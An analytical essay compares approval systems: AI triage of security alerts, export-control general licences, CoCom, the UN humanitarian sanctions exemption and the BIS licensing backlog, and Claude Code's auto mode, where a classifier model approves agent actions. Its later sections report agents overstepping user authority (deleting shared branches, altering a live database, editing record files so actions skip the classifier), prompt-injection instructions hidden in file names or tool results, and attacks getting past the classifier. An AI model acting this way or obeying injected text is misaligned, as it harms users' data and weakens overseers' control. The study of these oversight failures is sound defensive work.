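Grouping puts related alerts into a single case. Analysts interviewed for the 2022 study trusted alarms that combined several sources more than alerts from a single tool, especially when they had written the correlation rule themselves. Grouping might have helped at Target, where Symantec's and FireEye's products both flagged the same server, because two independent warnings about one machine are harder to dismiss than a single alert with a generic name.

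Grouping alerts risks hiding an attack among harmless ones. If a faulty backup program produces 300 alerts on a server and an intruder produces one, an analyst who recognises the fault may close all 301. An AI approval body that merged duplicate requests could similarly approve a request that differed from the others in an important detail.

Grouping alerts has also not ended the overload. In *Anton's Alert Fatigue*, Chuvakin, a security specialist at Google, blames growing computer systems, a larger number of poorly integrated tools, and centres that kept working by hand when they could no longer hire enough people.

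With automatic closure, a program dismisses alerts it classifies as harmless, and nobody reads them. Chuvakin asks whether a centre should accept 10% more missed attacks in return for 90% fewer false positives, given that a single missed intrusion can compromise the whole organisation.

Whether a filter that discards some real attacks is worth using depends on how many attacks analysts catch without it. Suppose that 1,000 alerts include ten real attacks, and that a filter removes 90% of the false positives and one of the attacks. That leaves 108 alerts, nine of them real. If analysts caught seven attacks when they read all 1,000 alerts, they now need to catch eight of the nine to do better. That seems achievable with about a ninth of the reading. A manager may still refuse to use the filter, because everyone can see that it discarded an attack, whereas a tired analyst's mistake looks like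 bad luck.

Randomly sampling closed alerts finds very few missed attacks when such attacks are rare. If a program closes 10,000 alerts a day and one of them is a real attack, a random sample of 100 a day will find one attack about every 100 days. Random sampling works for medication alerts because mistaken overrides are fairly common. A security centre can learn more by staging harmless attacks and checking whether the program closes the alerts they cause.

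### Language models as analysts

Older triage programs learn from analysts' past decisions. One of them, AACT, closes alerts that look benign and passes critical ones to a person. *CORTEX* (2025) says that the leading systems of this kind have considerably reduced analysts' workload while rarely closing alerts about real attacks.

Language models can take over more of the investigation. CORTEX divides the work among several AI agents with roles modelled on those of human analysts. The agents collect evidence with software tools and must base their verdict on it. An ordinary classifier scores the alert it receives, whereas these agents could look up the laptop's owner and recent activity before deciding. Companies already sell similar products, advertised as investigating alerts from beginning to end, though CORTEX notes that they usually need a lot of computing power.

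AI that filters, ranks, groups or explains security alerts is now a substantial research field. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviewed 119 publications on it. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) found that research on AI in security operations relies too much on proprietary datasets, which other researchers generally can't use to repeat a test. The models also improve quickly, so an error rate measured in 2025 may be a poor guide to a system on sale in late 2026.

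A program can have a low error rate and still miss a large share of attacks. Suppose it receives 10,000 alerts, ten of which are real attacks, and closes 6,000, including three of the attacks. Only 0.05% of its closures are wrong, but it has missed 30% of the attacks. A buyer needs the second figure, which is much harder to measure because it requires knowing about all ten attacks.

Researchers often have only the analysts' verdicts to test a triage program against. If a tired analyst closed a real attack and the program would have closed it too, the match counts as a success. A program trained on those verdicts may also learn the analysts' bad habits and apply them to every alert, whereas analysts are more careful on some days than on others.

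In most designs, people still handle the alerts that the software marks as serious or uncertain. They also supply facts that no log contains, such as a merger or an unannounced change to the network. In the 2022 survey, 18 of the 20 practitioners said that early analysis needed a human. But they answered before language models could investigate alerts, and only two of them used any machine-learning tool, so their view is weak evidence about current systems.

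Analysts who work with a language model may also read its summary instead of the logs. If the summary omits a suspicious login, they are unlikely to notice. Attackers can try to cause such an omission because they write some of the text the model reads, such as file names and email subject lines. For example, a file name could contain an instruction to treat the alert as a routine test. A human analyst would find that file name suspicious, but a model might follow the instruction.

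## General licences in export control and sanctions

An export-control office can publish a standing permission for routine sales of sensitive products, so that its staff only have to examine the rest. Similarly, an engineer can tune a security tool to ignore a harmless pattern so that analysts don't have to read alerts about it.

Suppose an Irish company makes high-precision machine tools, which are dual-use goods because a buyer could also use them to make missile parts. To sell one to a factory in India, the company applies for an individual licence, names the buyer and the intended use, and waits for officials to decide. To sell the same tool to a factory in Canada, it can use a general licence, which is a published permission that anyone who meets its conditions may use. This is the legal form of a pre-authorized category. No official examines the Canadian sale beforehand. The company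 judges for itself whether it meets the conditions, and is liable if it is wrong.

Some licences fall between individual and general ones. Under European Union law, for example, a large project authorisation lets one exporter send a category of goods to named buyers for a single big project, such as a power station.

The United States calls similar permissions License Exceptions. BXA, then the US export-control office, wrote in 1995 that only a small percentage of the exports under its rules required an application. Exporters who use an exception certify that they have met its terms, according to Chan Robles' *Title 15*, an online copy of the regulations. A false claim therefore breaks the rules even if no official looked at the sale.

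### The parts of an EU general authorisation

EU001 is the EU's general authorisation for exports to close partners. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* sets out the items and destinations it covers and the conditions for using it. Exporters are also subject to other rules.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Goods | Everything on the EU's dual-use list, except a shorter list of especially sensitive items |
| Destinations | Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States |
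| Exclusions | No exports for use in weapons of mass destruction, and none to customs free zones |
| Registration | A member state may require it before first use |
| Records | The exporter keeps its documents for at least five years |
| Reporting | Each member state decides what exporters must report |
| Withdrawal | National authorities can bar an exporter from using the authorisation |

Like the Goods Review List for Iraq, the goods rule lists the exceptions and allows everything else. When the EU adds a product to its dual-use list, EU001 covers that product automatically unless the EU also adds it to the sensitive list, which includes certain nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens.

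The exclusion for weapons applies if the exporter knows of the intended use or the authorities have warned it about that use. This gives a careless company a reason to ask its customers few questions. The ban on free zones deals with the risk that goods will be sent on to somewhere the authorisation does not cover. A trader can do this easily from a free zone because the goods have not formally entered the country's market.

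Authorities use registration mainly to identify whom to inspect, not to approve exports. Under wording that dates from before the 2021 regulation, registration is automatic, and European Union authorities must acknowledge it within ten working days. In Ireland, exporters must register and notify the minister in writing, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Union General Export Authorisation guidance*. They cite the authorisation on the customs declaration, and the department makes each exporter responsible for assessing whether its goods qualify.

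Withdrawing a general authorisation is a useful penalty because it doesn't require a criminal trial. The exporter can still trade, but it has to apply for individual licences and wait for approval.

Governments still argue over general licences, but about a class of exports rather than each sale. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2020) records that, during negotiations on the 2021 regulation, a revised draft excluded 15 more destinations, including Malaysia and Israel, from one planned authorisation. A government that distrusted one of those destinations could settle the matter once, in the negotiations.

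### CoCom and its weekly exceptions

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies reviewed one another's sensitive exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in 1950 and had fifteen members by 1953. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* describes it as an informal organisation without a treaty, made up of Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Its decisions had to be unanimous and had no legal force.

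CoCom kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. The industrial list had three levels of control, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress. Members agreed not to sell List I goods unless CoCom granted an exception. They could sell List II goods up to a fixed quantity, and List III goods as well, but for List III they had to monitor how the buyer used the goods and report the sale to CoCom.

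A company that wanted to sell a List I computer to Poland applied to its own government, which submitted a request to CoCom. The other governments studied the request at home, and their delegates met weekly in Paris to decide. In Washington, five departments reviewed each request with advice from the CIA and passed disagreements up to more senior officials.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
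|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

At the 1975 rate, delegates had about 35 requests for each weekly meeting. Over the four years, they refused about 2% of the requests they decided.

CoCom looks less lenient when measured by the value of sales. In 1976 it approved sales worth $162 million and refused sales worth $24 million, while applicants withdrew requests worth $187 million, some perhaps to avoid a refusal. The refusal rate also leaves out sales that governments never submitted. CoCom let members go ahead with a refused export in their national interest, but they did so only about a dozen times in thirty years. Governments far more often kept awkward cases away from CoCom, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

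As in the Iraq committee, one member caused most of the refusals. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that CoCom refused in 1977. American companies made about 42% of all requests in the four years, but by the Office of Technology Assessment's case counts, none of the 101 refused requests came from them. One likely reason is that Washington had already screened their requests under its own stricter rules. Some foreign governments and businesses suspected a commercial motive, while others blamed the cumbersome American procedure.

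That procedure was slow. CoCom was supposed to decide within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension and further weekly extensions if the requesting member agreed. When GAO examined 76 requests from 1977, it found that the United States reserved its opinion more often than other members and took longer to give one. Some American officials didn't know that the deadlines existed.

CoCom also let governments approve the sale of some goods themselves. If goods fell below technical limits in CoCom's control list, called Administrative Exception Notes, a government only had to notify CoCom of the sale, according to a summary of changes to US export law held by the Reagan Library. Under those changes, American exporters no longer needed prior approval to ship such goods to other CoCom countries. The US Commerce Department expected this to eliminate 15,000 to 25,000 licences a year, or 10–15%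 of the total.

French officials wanted to go further and replace discussion of individual sales with general guidelines that each country would apply. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, largely works that way. Members agree on control lists but make their own licensing decisions, so none can veto another's exports.

### The UN exemption for humanitarian aid

An asset freeze forbids people to make money or other resources available to a listed person or group. This can stop an aid organisation from working in an area that a listed group controls, because working there may require paying the group taxes, fees or road tolls.

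Before December 2022, only a few UN sanctions regimes had a standing exemption for aid. Under the others, an organisation generally needed a government to ask a UN sanctions committee for permission to make a payment that the sanctions prohibited, and any committee member could object. Many organisations and their banks did not go ahead because of the risk. According to the Global Observatory, aid work suffered because donors, banks and companies overcomplied, refusing even lawful transactions, and because aid organisations were themselves cautious.

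On 9 December 2022, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which replaced most of those individual permissions with a general one. Under the resolution, payments and goods needed for humanitarian aid, or for other activities that support basic human needs, "are permitted and are not a violation of the asset freeze" (quoted in The Global Observatory's *One Year On*, 2023). The exemption covers UN agencies and other specified kinds of aid organisation, which must make reasonable efforts to keep listed groups from benefiting.

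According to HLS PILAC's *Res. 2664 Interpretive Note* (2023), the resolution's exemption applies to all the Security Council's asset freezes, and to future sanctions regimes unless the Council decides otherwise. A state that wants to remove the exemption from a new regime therefore has to persuade the rest of the Council.

Some states feared that armed groups would exploit the exemption, and the Council at first limited it to two years for sanctions on ISIL and al-Qaida. In December 2024 it removed the time limit. By then, according to The Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024), aid organisations, states and UN sanctions experts had reported no evidence that the exemption had led to aid being diverted or significantly increased incidental benefits to listed groups. The International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian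 Action* (2024) also found that the exemption had helped aid work, and found no reported evidence of abuse.

This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Much of it comes from organisations that benefit from the exemption, and diversion is hard to detect in places that monitors cannot safely visit.

The exemption covers only asset freezes, so an aid organisation that wants to bring restricted metal goods into North Korea still needs a committee's permission. Harvard Law School's *Res. 2664 and Counterterrorism Measures* (2024) points out that states must also suppress terrorist financing and make support for terrorism a crime, and that these duties can hinder aid too. Countries must also put the exemption into their own law. The US Treasury issued rules to do so eleven days after the vote, according to *The Treasury Department Implements Security Council Resolution Establishing a Humanitarian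 Carveout* (2023).

Banks remain cautious even where the law is clear. The Stimson Center's *The Limits of UN Security Council Resolution 2664* reports that companies still withdraw from sanctioned countries because they fear fines, which leaves aid agencies without suppliers and makes it hard to pay local staff. Part of the problem is that individual governments impose their own sanctions, which overlap with the UN's.

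A bank might refuse a lawful payment because the expected fine exceeds what it would earn. If it earns $500 on a transfer and sees a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 million fine, the expected fine is $1,000, so accepting loses it $500 on average. A general licence removes the wait for a government's permission, but it does not oblige anyone to use it. Regulators would also have to convince banks that they will not be punished for relying on the licence in good faith.

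### The American backlog of 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides individual licence applications for dual-use exports. By law, it must resolve each application within 90 days or refer it to the president. It began pausing many reviews in early February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). By August, officials were calling the backlog the worst in more than thirty years, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*.

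The official averages are much less dramatic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* says it processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 days in fiscal year 2023. By this measure, nearly all the slowdown came before the pause.

But the average covers only applications that BIS has finished. Suppose it receives 100 applications, decides 80 of them in 40 days each and leaves the other 20 untouched for a year. During that year, the reported average is 40 days. If it then decides those 20 after 400 days each, the average for all 100 rises to 112 days, even though BIS has cleared the backlog.

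The annual report does not give the number of pending applications. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received. She noted that BIS had processed 20% fewer in 2025 than its average for 2019–2023.

Companies report much longer waits than the official average. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the American think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents put their average review time above 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, most of them in the semiconductor industry, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (August 2026) reported that 66% of companies had licences pending for at least three months, and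 31% for one to two years. These companies also have a commercial interest in faster approvals, and exports to China probably need closer review than most.

Volume is only part of the explanation. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage while BIS leaders decided on policy. Hiring more licensing officers would not solve that, just as more UN staff would have done little to release the contracts that members of the Iraq committee had put on hold. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also cites staff turnover and a long government shutdown. GAO reported in 2025 that BIS had not assessed its long-term staffing needs as its workload grew.

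Delays also affected sales to close allies. Licences for chip exports to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). EU001 covers all three countries, so a European company could ship most dual-use goods there without applying for an individual licence.

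BIS presents some of the change as an improvement. It accuses the previous administration of "rubber-stamping" for granting more than 2,100 licences involving companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face extra export restrictions. BIS says it granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Neither number shows how carefully officials read the applications, since officials can refuse almost everything with as little examination as approving it would take.

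In April 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill that would require decisions within 90 days, regular reports to Congress and an audit of the licensing process, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* (2026). A rule that BIS issued in November will probably bring in more applications. It requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also removes two licence exceptions for AI chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

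### False declarations and front companies

A general licence depends heavily on what the exporter declares. If the licence covers machine tools up to a certain precision, a company can describe a more precise machine as one within the limit. It can also describe the goods correctly and lie about where they are going.

US prosecutors allege a case of the second kind. In March 2026 they charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The charges are unproven, and the case does not depend on a general licence in the strict sense. But the alleged method would defeat any permission based on destination, because each front company would look like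 an acceptable buyer in an acceptable country.

The November rule is meant to make such schemes harder. A supplier has to find out about a data centre's customers, and if the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions, as it might if the rule depended only on what the supplier knew. Recipients headquartered in the United States don't need a licence in the five newly restricted countries, but they must report monthly.

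### Split orders

A licence with a limit on value or quantity gives people a reason to split large orders into small ones. If the limit is $5,000 per shipment, a buyer can order $50,000 of parts in ten shipments.

The US exception for low-value shipments forbids splitting orders to get under the limit. It also caps a year's exports to one recipient at twelve times the single-order limit, or $60,000 in this example. The yearly cap is easier to enforce than the ban on splitting because officials don't have to prove that ten orders were really one. A buyer with several front companies could still get around the cap if nobody notices that the companies are connected.

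The November rule on AI chips adds up computing power instead of money. A supplier needs a licence if a data centre will provide a company based in China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly equal to 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS counts linked data centres together. A Chinese company that rented 500 H100s at each of three linked sites would be below the limit at each site but have nearly twice the limit in total. If the sites were not linked, the rule might not apply.

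Restrictions on named companies have a similar weakness, since a listed company can trade through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS adopted a rule extending the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. The parties' stakes are added together, so one stake of 30% and another of 20% are enough. BIS then suspended the rule, most recently until 10 January 2027, in line with the US–China trade truce, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

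### Outdated lists and few inspections

Permissions based on technical descriptions go out of date as products change. CoCom revised its lists every three or four years, but computers, which dominated the requests for exceptions, changed much faster. A list that is too strict for current technology creates needless applications, while a list that is too loose lets dangerous goods through unseen, so that mistake may take longer to discover.

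US controls on AI chips have been too loose at times. Nvidia could export its H20 chip to China without a licence until 2025, when BIS decided to require one. The rules also focused on physical shipments, while Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in other countries and use them over the internet. The main aim of the November rule is to stop this. BIS issued the rule but, according to Katten, says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

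Regular reviews help, but officials have to act on what they find. According to Warren's letter, BIS added no organisations to the Entity List between October 2025 and late July 2026, and Reuters had reported that BIS was holding off on listing more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks.

Inspections after shipment can catch some of what the lists and declarations miss. BIS carried out 1,786 such checks in the 2025 fiscal year, equal to about 6% of the licence applications it processed in 2025. It must have checked a far smaller share of all controlled exports, since most of them need no application.

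Even rare inspections can deter people who cheat often. If officials check 1% of shipments at random, someone who makes one illegal shipment has a 1% chance of being checked, while someone who makes 50 has about a 40% chance of being checked at least once. For this to deter them, inspectors must recognise the diversion and the penalty must outweigh the profit. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, the legal maximum of $252 million for exporting to a company on the Entity List. But few violations are as visible as the sale of large factory machines.

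## Coding agents that ask permission, and the model that replaced the human approver

Many users of AI coding agents have chosen not to approve commands one at a time, much as an export office stops reviewing individual sales once it publishes a general licence covering them. In August 2026, the developer of one such agent went further and began having a second AI model handle the approvals by default.

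The agent is Claude Code, made by Anthropic. A user asks in plain words for something, such as a bug fix, and Claude Code reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Some commands can do serious damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions one case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and another in which an agent tried to alter a live database.

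Claude Code originally stopped for the user's approval before nearly every edit or command. Users can still choose this setting, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls Manual mode. Each approval request is a small escalation, and a long task can produce dozens or hundreds of them.

### Single prompts and whole plans

Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so careful users would also have approved nearly all of them. The standing rules users wrote for themselves are better evidence that many no longer wanted to read the prompts.

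By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. These seem to be shares of all users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

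These rules work like general export licences with hardly any conditions. When an export office issues a general licence, it at least excludes the most sensitive goods and keeps the power to inspect.

Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single prompts. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and doing so wastes little work when the agent hasn't started, so the higher rate doesn't mean they found 13 times as many dangers. But they evidently read the plans, perhaps because a plan comes once, in ordinary language, and concerns choices they care about.

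A sensible plan can still lead to a dangerous step. An agent whose plan says "Remove outdated branches" might run a command that deletes a colleague's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An approval body that approved plans instead of individual actions would get fewer and more readable requests, but it would need another way to check that the actions stayed within the plan.

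### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By mid-November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide.

In auto mode, an AI model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It doesn't review all of them.

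| Tier | Actions | Review before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything a user's narrow rules allow | None |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project | None, because users can normally inspect and undo them later |
| 3 | Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests | The classifier |

Auto mode ignores the very broad rules described above, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

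The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it allows an action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage examines the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

Adding the second stage greatly reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases of overreach, in which Claude tried something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. The first stage missed 6.6% of these, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

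The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It left out the results because a file or web page could contain hidden instructions from an attacker. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching overreach.

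The restriction also means that if Claude cancels a computing job called abc123, the classifier can't check whether Claude looked up the right job or guessed. The principle is still worth copying, because in the power-grid example at the start, the agent wrote the case for its own request and the delegates relied on a summary of that case.

### The tester study

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

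The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% for commands that appeared early in a session to about 5% for those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything at first and then tired, but these testers were already missing five out of six dangerous commands early on. Breaks and shorter sessions would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem. Testers who approved without reading would have moved through prompts faster, so they could have been more common among those who reached the fiftieth prompt, which may partly explain the later drop.

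The study has other limits. Anthropic, which benefits when customers let its agent run for longer, commissioned it and published the results in a product announcement. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and programmers might read more carefully if a command could delete their company's database. However, people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The 89% doesn't account for false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier 0.4% figure suggests that this classifier was far more selective, but that figure comes from different data.

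Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the software had flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about six harmful sessions among the flagged manual ones and seven among the flagged auto mode ones.

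The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that the classifier is better than people who click through prompts. In its earlier post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. In August the company still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems real customers depend on). Nearly all requests reaching an AI approval body would be at least that serious.

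### Tests by outsiders

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims (Willison, 2026). He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a bad decision can do less harm.

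Anthropic commissioned some outside tests. In one, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to take over Claude Code with hidden instructions, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so the test is weak evidence about the classifier. In another, Apollo Research designed attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

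Some independent results are much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests, most of them deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job" on a system where other people had jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of these, or 81%.

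Part of the problem was the second tier. The test projects contained files that recorded which jobs or stored items existed. When the agent couldn't find the normal command for removing an item, it often edited the record instead, and such edits skip the classifier. These edits accounted for 51 of the unsafe actions. The designers of auto mode had assumed that edits inside a project were fairly harmless. The people who drew up the Goods Review List had to make a similar assumption about anything they left off it.

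The classifier examined the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them (70%). It also blocked 32% of the safe actions it examined. It was more likely to flag a command that deleted many things at once than one that deleted a single item belonging to someone else.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, so their rate describes how auto mode handles hard cases rather than how often it fails in daily use.

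Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, studied commands that look harmless. The command "make clean" normally deletes files left over from building a program, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, so an approver who reads only the command can't tell what it will do. In one of their examples, that file makes the command delete the source code.

In 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, the agent caused harm 71.6% of the time with no approval system and 62.7% of the time with auto mode. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 19.7% and 14.8%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so these results reflect auto mode's design more than Claude's abilities.

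Their alternative first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and shows the approver what changed. If the approver refuses, the system restores the earlier state. With the same models inside Claude Code, this reduced harm in the hidden-harm tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. In their own test system, an approver that read only the conversation blocked 61.8% of harmless commands worded identically to harmful ones, compared with 1% when it had a report of the effects.

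An approval body could ask for similar trial runs when an action affects only software. Trial runs are less reliable for a power grid, because engineers would have to use a simulation, which might leave out the part that fails. They are useless for actions such as releasing a model's weights, where the danger comes from what other people do afterwards.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, says researchers have to test the classifier inside Claude Code because Anthropic has not released it separately. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that an outside researcher built a working attack that ran malicious code despite auto mode, and that Anthropic described the classifier as a best effort, not a security guarantee.

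### Why a reviewing model may share the agent's mistakes

A reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent. If an agent overreaches in 1% of its actions and the reviewer misses 10% of those, one action in 1,000 wrongly gets through. If the reviewer misses 70%, as in the ambiguous cases above, seven in 1,000 do.

A reviewer's score on a general list of dangerous commands can't settle which rate applies. The agent's mistakes are not a random sample of dangerous commands, because they are the ones that already seemed acceptable to a language model. The results for auto mode differ a great deal between these kinds of test:

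| Dangerous actions in the test | Share the classifier allowed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands inserted into testers' sessions | 11% |
| Claude's own overreach in ordinary work | 17% |
| The agent's overreach in the ambiguous-request test, where the classifier examined it | 70% |

Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Ambiguous cases are harder for any reviewer, and Anthropic changed the classifier between tests.

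When Anthropic examined the overreach that its classifier had missed, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and Claude might overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned. If Claude infers too much from that request, a reviewer trained in a similar way could easily do the same. Hiding Claude's explanations from the reviewer prevents Claude from persuading it, but both could still reach the same wrong conclusion independently.

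The agent and the reviewer may be the same model. In March 2026 the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even if the user had chosen a different model for the main work, according to documentation that Willison quoted. Ji and colleagues used the same model as the agent. They didn't test a different reviewer on the same actions, so it's unclear how many of the misses came from using one model for both jobs.

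Models can also be biased towards work that resembles their own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude 5.5 models, lists this as a possible flaw in its method, because Claude models helped grade reviews by other Claude models.

Choosing a reviewer from another company may help less than it seems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on harmless but vague instructions and found that they overstepped the user's limits consistently across models. In Wu and colleagues' test of auto mode, the agent and the classifier came from different companies, and most of the hidden harm still got through. The classifier couldn't see what the invoked program would do, and using another company's model would not have changed that.

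People miss some of the same dangers too. The published totals from the tester study imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0%, with the classifier alone, to only 89.6%. A careful specialist would presumably have added more than these testers did, but an approval body would gain very little by having tired delegates check what an AI reviewer had already allowed.

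In a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies. They warn that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight, and they call for research on how to check it.

### When only refusals reach the user

In Manual mode, the user must first approve any command outside their own rules. In auto mode, those commands run unless the classifier blocks them. When it does, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code asks the user for approval again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

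The user can also open a list of recent refusals and tell Claude to retry one. This lets the user correct the classifier only when it was too strict. Dangerous actions that the classifier missed are not on the list, because they have already run.

At the error rates in Anthropic's first evaluation, 10,000 harmless actions and 20 dangerous ones would produce about 40 mistaken refusals and 17 correct ones, and about three dangerous actions would go through. A user who reviewed all 57 refusals would find that 70% were mistakes and would see none of the three misses. The user would naturally want to loosen the rules, but the refusals wouldn't show whether the rules were already too loose.

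States that saw only a reviewing model's refusals would have the same problem. They could overrule mistaken refusals, but would need a separate audit to find mistaken approvals. They would also have to agree on whose model to use.

Users now give consent earlier and in vaguer terms. Someone answering a prompt sees the exact command, while the classifier has to infer from an earlier request what the user would accept. The classifier gives direct instructions a lot of weight. In the tests for *Ajar*, auto mode allowed every proposed action when the researchers included an instruction to take that action in the user's message.

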